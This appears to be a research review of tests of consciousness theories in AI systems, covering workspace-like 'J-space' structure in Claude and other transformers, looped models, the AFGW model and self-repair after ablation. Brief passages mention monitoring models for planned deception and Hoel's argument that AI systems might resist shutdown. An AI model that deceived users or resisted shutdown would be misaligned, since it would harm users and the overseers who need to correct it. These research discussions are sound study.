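Experiment 3 also used the perturbational complexity index, a measure from research on unresponsive patients. Clinicians stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response at the scalp. They turn the response into a grid of ones and zeros that marks where and when the pulse changed activity, then measure how far a compression algorithm can shrink the grid. The more the response differs from place to place, the less it compresses. According to *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*, the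 index should be higher when cortical areas interact more. In earlier work, patients in a vegetative state scored between 0.19 and 0.31, and minimally conscious patients scored between 0.32 and 0.49.

Phua's version, PCI-A, injects a pulse of noise into an agent and compresses the record of its internal states afterwards. A simple reading of integrated information theory predicts a higher PCI-A for an agent whose parts share a workspace, but PCI-A was lower with the workspace than without it.

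| Agent | PCI-A |
|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.84 |
| Recurrent | 0.78 |
| Workspace | 0.33 |

Phua suggests that a shared workspace makes the agent's units behave similarly, so their activity compresses well, and that the workspace may also return activity to a few familiar patterns after a disturbance. The other agents may score highly because the noise makes their behaviour erratic. Random sequences hardly compress, so disordered activity is scored as complex.

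The feedforward agent's score is the clearest sign that PCI-A does not measure integration, since a feedforward network has none under integrated information theory. Albantakis applies the same reasoning to the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex but, according to the theory, contributes nothing to experience because its anatomy is modular and mostly feedforward. Phua therefore treats the result as a warning about transferring the index to artificial agents, not as evidence against the theory or the index's use in patients. The comparison is also difficult because PCI-A, as Phua defines it, records the workspace, and two of the three agents have none, so their scores must describe some other internal state.

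Phua then asked whether the measures together predict how much accuracy an agent loses in unfamiliar conditions. The global broadcast index accounted for about 15% of the variation. Adding the difference in PCI-A between correct and incorrect trials brought this to 17%, and adding the Type-2 AUROC brought it to 37%. Higher values of these supposed markers of consciousness predicted larger losses in this test. The measures also partly reflect whether an agent has a workspace or a self-model, because Phua set the broadcast index to 0 for agents without a workspace, and the AUROC is about 0.5 for every agent without a self-model. Phua acknowledges this about the AUROC and leaves it out of the main combined score.

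### How far the conclusions reach

Phua concludes that the theories describe complementary layers, with a workspace that gives access to information and a self-model that checks it. The agents provide little independent support for this, because Phua built them in those layers and gave each layer its own job. A supporter of a rival theory could connect the same parts differently and get a different pattern of losses.

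This matters for proposals to rely on ablation. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (2026), which describes another small agent built around proposed indicators, warns that such signatures are easy to engineer and asks for ablation evidence linking each one to its mechanism. Phua's first two experiments provide such evidence, but a designer who makes one component the only route to a behaviour has also engineered the ablation result. An ablation is more informative when the network had another route to the behaviour that training could have used.

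Phua says the agents are not conscious and calls them reference implementations of the theories. Phua sees their success on the theories' tests as a reason to worry about "pseudo-consciousness" in AI, but still considers such tests worthwhile, arguing that a mechanism that fails to produce its predicted effects even in a simple system is unlikely to explain the biological phenomenon.

Phua also names more practical limits. The grid worlds are simple, and noise might accumulate differently over longer tasks or with continuous movements. Twenty seeds per group are enough to detect a collapse, but a smaller difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. The confidence output learned from labels that marked each of the agent's answers as right or wrong, and Phua leaves open whether an agent could learn equally accurate confidence from rewards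 alone.

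## Workspace-like structure in language models that were not built with one, 2026

In the experiments so far, researchers designed the workspace, and the network without one was often an ordinary transformer. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that an ordinary transformer can acquire something like a workspace during training. They described such a structure in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the model's architecture does not separate specialised modules from a shared store, and that its training does not explicitly reward such a separation.

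If a transformer can learn its own workspace, the earlier comparisons are harder to interpret, because adding another may bring little benefit even though workspaces are useful. It is unclear whether transformers as small as those in Goyal and colleagues' experiments learn one. The evidence for learned workspaces also differs from the earlier evidence, because it comes mostly from reading, editing and lesioning trained models, not from training a variant that lacks the structure.

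### The Jacobian lens

A transformer holds a list of numbers for each word in its text, called the word's state, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model compares the state with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary, and the best matches are its candidates for the next word. The Jacobian lens estimates how a state in a middle layer affects this choice. For layer $\ell$ it is the matrix

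$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state at that layer and $h_{\text{final}}$ the state after the last one. Each entry is the change in one number of the final state per small change in one number of the middle state, averaged over many texts. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the lens gives word $w$ the score $u_w^{T} J_\ell h_\ell$, where $u_w$ is the word's stored vector.

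As an invented example, suppose a state consists of only two numbers. Raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the score of "France" in every text. Raising the second by 1 adds 3 in half of all texts and subtracts 3 in the other half. The average effects are 2 and 0, so the lens gives no weight to the second number, however much it affects the score in a particular text. Dehaene and Naccache regard this averaging as central to the method, because averaging picks out content that the model is generally ready to report.

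The lens also gives each word a direction in the middle layer, $d_w = J_\ell^{T} u_w$, scaled to length 1. Experimenters can remove a concept by deleting the state's component along that direction, or exchange the components of two concepts. The "J-space" consists of all the states that a few word directions can build:

$$\sum_w a_w d_w, \qquad a_w \ge 0, \qquad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_w \text{ above zero}$$

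Without the limit $k$, sums of word directions could probably reproduce almost any state in a model such as Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 150,000 word directions and only 5,120 numbers in a state. With the limit, the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer of Claude.

### What swaps and ablations changed

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for the passage's language, Claude answered "French". It also gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and the franc as the country's currency before the euro. Merely making the word "French" more likely would not easily explain the answer "Bonjour". But when Claude continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, so routine next-word prediction evidently used other information.

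The contents of the J-space also depend on the task. Claude tracks the number of characters in a line, which helps it predict line breaks, but the count enters the J-space only when a task requires Claude to use it deliberately. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7.

Ablating the strongest J-space content left most of Claude's basic abilities intact and impaired tasks that need flexible reasoning. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, adds that the ablated model used less introspective and first-person language. Two narrower tests came out of Dehaene and Naccache's correspondence with Anthropic:

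- Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected naming, but made Claude fail to avoid the word about five times as often. Removing it from later layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction.
- In a list where "violin" at the start always meant "river" at the end, ablating the J-space impaired the prediction when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. This result is preliminary.

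The first test is more convincing because the same lesion had different effects on two tasks that used the same text and concept. General damage to the model would probably have affected both.

Wang and Reid tested an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B, on 36 questions that it had previously answered correctly. When they removed the direction of the concept that each question was about, it still answered 72% correctly, compared with 100% when they removed an unrelated word's direction. It answered 64% correctly when they removed the ten directions that best described each state, and 97% when they removed ten random word directions. The chosen directions matter, but Qwen could answer most of these questions without them.

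In at least one experiment, the decisive information lay outside the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured a behaviour it calls acceptance, which occurred in 46.7% of cases without an edit. Swapping only the J-space component between states left the rate between 45.0% and 46.7%, whether the component contained 5 word directions or 200. Swapping everything else reduced the rate to 0%, the same as swapping the whole state. A workspace that integrates evidence should have had more effect than this, even though the rest of the state is much larger and would be expected to carry more information.

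### Whether it counts as a global workspace

The blogger izaktait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, objects that a transformer has no single store that could broadcast content back to its modules, because its layers only pass results forward during a pass. Dehaene and Naccache also count the lack of autonomous recurrent activity as a key difference from the brain, but they note as mitigating factors that successive layers may stand in for successive moments and that every word Claude writes becomes part of its next input.

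The second factor is a weak substitute for broadcast, since the chosen word is the only J-space content that returns to the first layer. The first factor is more promising, because Claude's J-space resembles the feedforward workspace that Doerig and colleagues sketched. Gurnee and colleagues found that many different circuits write to the J-space and read from it. But the workspace Doerig and colleagues sketched has broadcast only if later layers contain copies of the earlier modules, and an ordinary transformer's layers all have different weights.

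The capacity of the J-space is also disputed. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that it holds about 25 concepts, while estimates for human working memory are typically three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the method inflates the number by counting several words for the same idea separately. Anthropic's later analysis found only one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total.

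Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of all-or-none ignition. Anthropic then tested ambiguous inputs and found that early layers represented the ambiguity, while later ones switched quickly to one interpretation. Claude was moderately worse at arithmetic while holding a concept in mind, which suggests some competition for capacity. The commentary is informed but not independent, since Dehaene co-developed the theory and he and Naccache discussed drafts with Anthropic's team.

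Hoel objects to the starting point, arguing in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, on The Intrinsic Perspective, that workspace theory reduced to its bare minimum is only a theory of reportability, and that such a theory is scientifically trivial. The lens does select content by its effect on words, so it is unsurprising that the content is reportable. But this does not guarantee that swapping a language will change the answer to a question about currency. Hoel's objection therefore weighs more against using reportability as evidence of consciousness than against the finding that reportable content takes part in reasoning.

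Hoel's paper on qualiaphobic networks says that the debate has turned to whether researchers warped global workspace theory beyond its basic definitions to make it apply, and cites a manuscript by the philosopher David Chalmers, *Is the Jacobian space a global workspace?* (August 2026). The J-space partly fits the indicators from Butlin and colleagues. It has selection and wide availability to later layers, but its capacity limit depends partly on the chosen $k$, and Claude has neither designed modules nor a path back to earlier layers within a pass. "Workspace-like" is a fair description, but calling the J-space a global workspace depends on accepting later layers as the audience for a broadcast.

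### Whether the J-space records who did what

The sentences "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same concepts in different roles. To understand either, a model has to bind each role, such as the one who treats, to a filler, such as the doctor. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space holds such bindings or only an unordered set of concepts. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three models with 600 groups of four sentences. Each group varied both a person's role and their position in the sentence, so word order alone could not reveal the role.

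They first trained simple classifiers to identify a person's role from the state at the end of the sentence, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. One classifier received the full state, a second only its J-space part (up to 16 word directions), and a third everything except that part. As a control, a fourth received a random part with the same number of dimensions.

| What the classifier received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
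|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random part of equal size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The models clearly represent the roles, but the J-space part contains less information about them than a random part does. More flexible classifiers did not change the order. But when Dawlah and colleagues tested classifiers on pairs of people not seen in training, all four kinds scored below chance at the end of the sentence. At the person's own name, the J-space classifier scored near chance, at 51% to 52%, while the others scored between 58% and 71%.

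The timing of this test may explain much of the result. The question "Who treated someone?" came after the sentence, and a state in these models cannot reflect later text, so Dawlah and colleagues looked in the J-space before the model had any reason to expect a question about roles. According to Gurnee and colleagues, routine information enters the J-space only when the task requires it. Putting the question first, or reading the J-space just before the answer, would better test whether the J-space can hold bindings.

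In the second experiment, Dawlah and colleagues pushed the model's state along a direction associated with a role. On Gemma-3-12B, this raised or lowered the log-odds of naming a given person by almost 1, while a random push of the same size changed them by 0.01. If the push had changed the binding, its effect should have depended on the person's actual role in the sentence. The effect depended on that role no more than the effect of a push along the direction of someone who was not in the sentence. The researchers found the direction by averaging the gradient of the difference between the two names' scores, which is close to how the Jacobian lens finds a word's direction, so the push probably just made one name more likely as an answer. A separate check of the editing method also failed on all three models, so the edits may have been too weak to change a binding.

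In the last experiment, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions from one layer. They compared the damage to questions about roles with the damage to questions about which person matched a professional cue, using

$$\Delta = \frac{B_0 - B_a}{B_0} - \frac{R_0 - R_a}{R_0}$$

where $B$ and $R$ are the model's average margins in favour of the right answer on the two kinds of question, before ablation ($0$) and after it ($a$). If ablation cut the first margin from 8 to 5 and the second from 4 to 3.6, for instance, $\Delta$ would be 0.375 − 0.1 = 0.275.

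In Gemma-3-27B-IT, ablating the state at the person's name reduced accuracy on roles from 99.0% to 74.0%. Removing random directions gave a $\Delta$ of only 0.006. Other versions of the lens gave similar results. In Qwen, $\Delta$ was 0.014, so the J-space seems to contribute little to binding there.

Dawlah and colleagues also count Gemma-3-12B as showing no damage specific to binding, but its $\Delta$ at the name was 0.273, compared with 0.101 for random directions. They set this result aside because the two kinds of question were not equally difficult before the ablation. The result is better described as inconclusive. On that reading, the experiment found one model that relies on the J-space for binding, one that apparently does not, and one that is unclear.

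The question matters for proposals to monitor AI systems through the J-space. Dawlah and colleagues give the example of a model planning to deceive its user and a user planning to deceive the model. A monitor that reads only a set of concepts could not tell these apart.

### The same tests on looped transformers

If the main objection to a workspace in an ordinary transformer is that it has no loops, a looped transformer should be a better candidate, because the same layers can receive the content again. Wang and Reid ran Gurnee and colleagues' tests on two looped transformers, Ouro (four loops) and Huginn (16 loops), and on an ordinary one, Qwen3.6-27B, for comparison.

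| Test | Gurnee and colleagues | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped concept appears among the model's top five words when it reports | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Swap changes a conclusion that depends on the concept | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Swap of an unstated intermediate step changes the answer | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Model names a concept that experimenters inject from outside | Reportable | No | 31% | 0% |
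| Words from a list that the lens can recover | About 25 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Wang and Reid conclude that all three models have the workspace-like structure. Huginn's low scores partly reflect its weakness at the tasks, since it solved only 28% of the two-step problems without any edit. The counts in the last row probably reflect the lens, since another way of decoding the same states roughly doubled or tripled them. The largest model scored lowest under both methods.

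The looped models differ in how an experimenter can reach their content. Wang and Reid had to fit a separate lens for each of Ouro's loops because a lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation in the first three. They applied the new lenses to the sentence "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The lenses showed "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" from the second loop onwards. But "Italy" disappeared when they mapped the second loop's content linearly into the third.

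They attribute this to Ouro's training, which requires a usable prediction at the end of every loop. Each loop seems to convert its results into a form close to output words, and the next loop rebuilds its workspace content from that. In Huginn, which lacks this requirement, an answer such as "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third repetition and stayed so through all 16, but each lens worked only within about two repetitions of the state it targeted.

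Edits followed the same pattern. The table gives the share of answers that changed after a swap. It also gives the share that stayed correct after Wang and Reid removed either one concept's direction or the ten directions that best described the state.

| Where the edit applied | Changed by swap | Kept, one direction removed | Kept, ten directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers | 42% | 72% | 64% |
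| Ouro, loops 2 to 4 | 38% | 71% | 0% |
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 21% | 100% | 14% |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 25% | 76% | 0% |
| Huginn, last three lens windows | 13% | 61% | 4% |
| Huginn, last window only | 13% | 61% | 0% |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 3% | 100% | 96% |

Removing one direction from Ouro's second loop had no effect because later loops restored the concept. Removing ten usually destroyed the answer, so later loops can restore only a limited amount. Swaps in a single loop also failed. After a swap in loop 2, the new answer often became more likely at first, but later loops recovered the original. By loop 4, the original answer was too well established to displace easily.

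Huginn's persistent content depends on the input that the core receives at every repetition, unlike the self-sustaining activity in Dehaene and colleagues' 1998 workspace. When Wang and Reid cut this input off halfway through, the answer's median rank in the vocabulary fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and soon reached chance. When they substituted another prompt's input, even as late as the twelfth repetition, Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials. Huginn continually recomputes the content and does not store it for more than about two repetitions.

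Recurrence did not make ignition sharper either. Wang and Reid found the narrowest transition in Qwen, at 0.10 on their scale, compared with 0.55 in Ouro. They found no transition within Huginn's readable windows. A scrambled control in Ouro gave a sharper transition (0.24) than the real test, so the measure may not capture ignition well.

These differences cannot be attributed to recurrence, because the three models also differ in size, training data and supervision, and Wang and Reid tested only one pretrained model of each type. Most results held when they repeated the tests on a version of Ouro with extra training in reasoning. This suggests that the results are stable, but that version has the same architecture and original training. Ouro's ability to name injected concepts may come from its training at every loop, as Wang and Reid suggest, but with one such model this is only a correlation.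 They say that determining the role of input re-injection requires training matched small looped models with and without it.

### Vision-language models

A model that takes both pictures and text is closer in one respect to the structure workspace theory describes, because its vision network is a separate specialised part. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the Jacobian lens to such models. They used one lens for the vision network and another for the language network that receives its output, and both lenses produce words as output. Image positions often far outnumber text positions, so they gave image, text and formatting positions equal weight when averaging the language network's lens.

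One experiment measured how readable the correct answer was in a late layer of Qwen3-VL-8B just before the model responded to each of 100 questions about photographs. The answer was more readable when the model received either the photograph or a sentence naming the answer than when it received neither. For one question about a skateboarding move, "grind" ranked ninth with a blank image and no helpful text, and first with the photograph, the sentence or both.

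A concept can be readable from a model's state without the model using it, so Huang and Wang tested for use by replacing one concept's components with another's. For example, they changed Canada to Australia and checked whether the answer to a question about the capital changed from Ottawa to Canberra. They report that such edits can redirect answers that take several steps of reasoning. The effects usually grew when they edited a larger set of word directions for each concept. Some growth is expected because a larger set changes more of the state, but there is also evidence that a single word is too narrow to capture a concept. For the Canadian flag, "maple" ranked only 116th in the lens's reading but was among the five directions that contributed most to reconstructing the state.

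Huang and Wang also followed a model through a controlled training run. Concepts became readable early, but the model began reliably selecting the concept relevant to the question later. This is useful for comparing variants because an early checkpoint has readable content without much selection, while a later one has both. However, the two checkpoints are not a matched pair, because training also improves many other abilities between them.

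The tested models varied in size and came from several families, but shared the main patterns despite differences in internal organisation. In this design, information flows from the vision network to the language network, with no return path that would let a workspace in the language network broadcast to the vision network. Huang and Wang use "conscious" only for functions associated with access and do not claim that the models have experiences.

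### Hoel's proposal to remove such structures

Hoel would like to remove workspace-like structure from AI systems, while most researchers who look for it hope to learn what it does. He proposes deliberately designing AI systems to be a poor fit for theories of consciousness, and calls such networks qualiaphobic.

Hoel's main reasons are moral and practical. If an AI system were provably not conscious, nobody could wrong it by shutting it down, resetting its memory or giving it unpleasant work, and it would have no suffering to prevent. A system that knew this about itself would also have no reason to resist shutdown for its own sake or to put its welfare above people's. He grants that it might still resist for other reasons, and that problems such as deception and human misuse would remain. The predicted effect on behaviour is speculative, since he reports no experiment in which such a justified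 belief made a system safer.

He suggests three strategies. One is to move a network towards a lookup table, which has almost no internal workings for a theory to refer to. Another is to prevent the kind of integration that a unified experience might require. The third is to remove whatever the leading theories require, and he cites the ablations in Claude as initial evidence that removing a workspace is possible. The lesioned model also lost some of the multistep reasoning that makes such systems useful, which is a likely drawback of this strategy.

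Proving that a workspace is gone would be harder than damaging it. Hoel notes that transformers can repair themselves after ablation, so the workspace might move somewhere the experimenters have not checked. He thinks methods for finding backup circuits could help, and he expects the problem to be no harder than others in the study of networks' internal workings. Ouro's recovery from the narrow ablation in its second loop shows how a test could mislead.

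An empty reading from the Jacobian lens would not prove that a model lacks a workspace. Wang and Reid point out that the lens cannot distinguish absent content from content that is present but not currently influencing the next word. A workspace could also use a code that does not correspond to single words. Even removing the workspace perfectly would count only against theories that require one, and Hoel accepts that this strategy offers the weakest guarantees about future theories.

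He also proposes to judge the programme partly by how convincing AI systems find the argument that they are not conscious. This is a poor check, because he argues in the same paper that their beliefs about this depend heavily on training. He acknowledges that some consciousness might remain in a qualiaphobic system and that overconfidence could then lead people to harm it.

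## Testing whether a trained network uses its workspace, November 2026

Gurnee and colleagues could change Claude's answers by swapping concepts in its J-space, but the model was too large for them to list every route by which information reaches an answer. By contrast, He and Wu built a small language model in which they could list every route between modules. They wanted to know whether a module that receives a message combines it with its own information or only repeats an answer that another module worked out. In both cases, the network answers correctly when the connection is intact and fails when an experimenter cuts it.

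### Two readers with separate memories

The model, AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), has 6.9 million parameters and answers questions about tiny worlds of four objects, four people and four places. Eight sentences describe each world, four like "The holder of football is Jeff" and four like "Jeff is in the room". One of the model's four modules can read only the sentences about who holds what, and another can read only those about where people are. The other two have no memory and only compete for the workspace.

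Answering "Where is Jeff?" requires one memory. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both, because one memory links the football to Jeff and the other links Jeff to the room. The type of question determines which reader answers. That reader is what He and Wu call the receiver, and they call the other reader the source. For the football question, the receiver is the reader with the locations.

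The model goes through four rounds to produce each word of its answer. In each round, a reader forms queries from its own state, the question, the answer so far and the current broadcast, and uses them to look up records in its memory. Every module $e$ then writes a packet of 640 numbers, $p_e$, and the packets compete to enter the next broadcast:

$$b^{r+1} = \sum_e \pi_e^r \, p_e^r$$

The weights $\pi_e^r$ are positive and, together with the weight of an empty option, add up to 1. All modules receive the broadcast before they read again, so the source can send the name "Jeff" in one round and the receiver can look up Jeff in the next.

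The output stage, which produces the words, has no access to the workspace. It receives only the question, the answer so far, the receiver's final state, and the words the receiver last looked up. A message can therefore affect the answer only through what the receiver does with it. He and Wu trained four main models on final answers alone, so the models had to learn for themselves what to broadcast.

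### Room, kitchen or hospital

Suppose that Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second world, called the donor, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers He and Wu ask the network "Where is the football?" in the first world, but replace the source's packet with the one the source wrote in the donor world.

| What the receiver does with the new message | How the answer comes about | Answer |
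|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Jeff has the football and is in the room | Room |
| Relays it | The message already contains the donor world's answer | Kitchen |
| Recombines it with its own memory | The message names Bill, and the receiver's records place Bill in the hospital | Hospital |

"Hospital" is wrong in both worlds. It would be correct only in a world that combined the donor's facts about who holds what with the first world's facts about locations, so He and Wu call it the hybrid answer.

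Transplants usually can't distinguish relay from recombination. For example, if the donor world differed only in who has the football, Bill would be in the hospital in both worlds, and a receiver would answer "hospital" whether it relayed or recombined. He and Wu therefore used only cases in which the three answers differ, and selected them from the worlds' records without looking at any model's output.

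They checked the method on four small networks whose wiring fixed the computation in advance. In the two relay networks, the receiver got only the source's packet, so the source had to compute the answer. In the two recombination networks, the source sent information about the person, and the receiver used it to search its own records. All four networks answered every question correctly, and all did badly without their channel. After the transplant, the relay networks always gave the donor's answer and the recombination networks always gave the hybrid answer, in 4,096 cases altogether.

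### Four tests

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model depend on the workspace? | Set every broadcast to zero | Accuracy fell by 69 to 78 points on questions that need both memories, and by at most 2.3 points on questions that need one |
| Does the receiver use the message's content? | Transplant the source's packet | 97.2% hybrid answers, compared with 0.4% without the transplant |
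| How does the content act? | Restore or install the receiver's queries | Each intervention had the predicted effect in 2,047 of 2,048 cases |
| Can one message serve several receivers? | Send one transplanted packet to three receivers | All three gave their own hybrid answers in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the transplant |

The four main models answered 98% of two-memory questions about new worlds correctly with the workspace on, and between 21% and 27% with it off. An ideal guesser with only the receiver's memory would get between 46% and 53%, so the missing information explains only part of the loss. The models had learned to depend on the broadcast more than their wiring required. The extra loss probably didn't occur because the zeros that replaced the broadcast were unfamiliar. In four similar models trained on fewer worlds, He and Wu also substituted an average broadcast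 or one from another world, and the models did about as badly.

After the transplant, 1.0% of answers matched the donor's and 0.7% matched the original. Transplanting a packet from the last round, which no module reads, changed nothing.

The test with several receivers comes closest to what workspace theory means by broadcast. He and Wu trained two separate models in which one source serves three receivers, with records of people's locations, colours and access rights. Replacing the packet with one that names a different person should therefore change each receiver's answer in its own way. The success rate was 84%, which is about as high as it could be, since these models got all three answers right in only 85% of ordinary cases.

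### Restoring and installing queries

A new broadcast can affect the answer by changing the queries the receiver uses to search its memory, or by entering the receiver's state directly. He and Wu separated these effects by controlling the queries in the last round.

They restored the queries by keeping the transplanted packet but giving the receiver the queries it had formed in the normal run. If the packet acted directly on the receiver's state, the answer would still change. They installed the queries by leaving the normal broadcast in place and giving the receiver the queries that the transplant had caused. The table shows the share of hybrid answers in each combination.

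| | Normal queries | Queries caused by the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Normal broadcast | 0.4% | 97.2% |
| Transplanted broadcast | 0.4% | 97.2% |

Once the queries are held fixed, the broadcast makes almost no further difference. Showing this requires both interventions, because if an effect depended on the new broadcast and the new queries together, restoring the old queries would remove it, but installing the new queries alone would not reproduce it.

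The queries also specify a particular person. After the transplant, the weight on Bill's record in the receiver's last lookup rose from about 0.01 to between 0.52 and 0.63. Random changes to the queries of the same size as the restoration left at least 93% of the transplant's effect. When He and Wu installed queries from a donor world in which a third person, Cara, had the football, the model gave Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases.

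The design may favour this mechanism, because the words that the receiver looks up go straight to the output stage. He and Wu trained four more models without that connection. In these models, the lookups spread over several rounds, but controlling the queries in those rounds still had the predicted effects in at least 98.8% of the answers that a transplant changed.

### Relay or recombination

In the main models, the source can't relay an answer because it has no records of locations. He and Wu therefore trained a pair of models whose source reads both memories and could answer alone. The two models have the same architecture and starting point, and differ only in their training data. One trained with the receiver's records randomised on every two-memory question, which made those records useless for finding the answer. The control trained with intact records. Both models had intact records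 at test time.

| Result, out of 512 questions | Trained with randomised records | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 512 | 510 |
| Correct answers with the workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Donor's answer after an ordinary transplant | 512 | 512 |
| Donor's answer when all three answers differ | 512 | 0 |
| Hybrid answer when all three answers differ | 0 | 512 |

One of the two models relays and the other, the control, recombines, but they look alike to an experimenter who only measures accuracy, switches off the workspace and tries an ordinary transplant. He and Wu confirmed the difference by altering one module's records at test time. The relaying model's answer followed the source's altered copy of the records in 1,168 of 1,171 cases, while the control's answer followed the receiver's altered records in all 1,171.

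Four models trained with randomised records in only a quarter of their examples relayed in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. But when the receiver's records were reliable, models recombined even when they didn't have to. He and Wu trained eight models in which either the source or the receiver could read both memories, and these gave the hybrid answer in 97% of cases. Another eight, trained on both kinds of question from the beginning, also recombined.

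He and Wu treat recombination as the computation that workspace theory describes. This is a little too strict, because a module that reports the workspace's content is also using it, and workspace theorists have always counted verbal report among its main uses. Still, a receiver that only relays the content does show that the network is not using its workspace to pool the knowledge of specialised modules, which is a common reason for building one.

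They also tested whether competition matters, using a control that Goyal and colleagues' workspace experiments lacked. Four matched models gave every module and the empty option a fixed weight of one fifth, so no packet could win. These models answered 2,001 of 2,048 questions correctly, compared with 2,006 for the main models. Transplanting a single packet produced somewhat fewer hybrid answers (1,835 instead of 1,990), as expected if the packet makes up only a fifth of the broadcast, but transplanting the source's packets from three rounds produced 2,001 in both groups. Learned competition concentrated the message in one packet but barely improved accuracy, perhaps because only one module has anything the receiver needs.

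### A broadcast that goes unused

He and Wu then removed the separation between memories. In this design, one module reads all the records, and the output stage can read the workspace directly. It still has four modules, four rounds, a competition to write and a broadcast to every module. Two such models correctly answered all 8,192 test questions about short stories in which people walk between places and pick things up.

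On a sample of 2,048 cases, setting the broadcast to zero changed no answers, and neither did replacing it in all four rounds with one from a different question about the same story. Zeroing everything the modules receive from the workspace, including a separate slot that holds the question, left 2,017 answers correct. The reader looks up the holder, keeps the result in its own state and then looks up the place.

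These models do use the workspace. When He and Wu hid it from the output stage, 405 of the 2,048 answers became wrong. The workspace had come to store words for the output stage, but the content it sent back to the modules had no function. Someone checking the architecture for broadcast (GWT-3) would find it, and the models' perfect accuracy would give no reason to doubt that the broadcast was useful.

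In AFGW, the split memory and the blocked path to the output prevent the network from bypassing the broadcast in these ways. They also limit how much the main models show about what networks learn by themselves, because He and Wu made communication necessary and left training to determine what the modules communicated.

### When ablation understates use

To see what happens when the readers can communicate another way, He and Wu gave two models a second connection between the readers and switched off the workspace in half of the training examples. Each model could then often answer through either route.

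| Measure, out of 512 questions | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 364 | 363 |
| Answers lost when the broadcast is zero | 22 | 6 |
| Answers lost when the broadcast comes from another world | 96 | 84 |
| Answers a transplant changes to the hybrid answer | 76 | 134 |
| Answers that random noise of equal size changes to it | 3 | 2 |

The models used the broadcast when it was present, but replacing it with zeros had little effect because they had learned to handle zeros during training. Zeroing a component can therefore understate its role as well as exaggerate it. This is consistent with *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of components in language models, which warns that zero is an arbitrary value for a model.

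Language models can also compensate for lesions that never occurred in their training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model. When they removed a middle layer, later layers made up about 70% of the resulting drop in the score of the model's preferred next word. Some later layers contributed more, and others that normally lower the score lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that silences random units during training, which researchers had suspected of causing this kind of compensation.

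In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several model families after removing individual attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, a step that rescales the model's state to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains.

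Self-repair can hide a component's importance almost completely. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

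Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, then ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Hoel's proposal for qualiaphobic networks would require searching for a hidden workspace after ablation, and that search could use the same before-and-after comparison.

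Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that such components lie dormant until something breaks. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of an important signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), while four language models judged whether statements were true. Within that range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the right answer roughly followed a straight line,

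$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

With invented values of 0.5 for $\text{own}_r$ and −1.5 for $\gamma_r$, the component contributes −1 normally, 0.5 when the signal is absent and 2 when it is reversed. It follows the same fixed rule in all three cases, and in the normal model it works against the signal. An experimenter who compared only the normal and ablated models might wrongly conclude that a backup had switched on.

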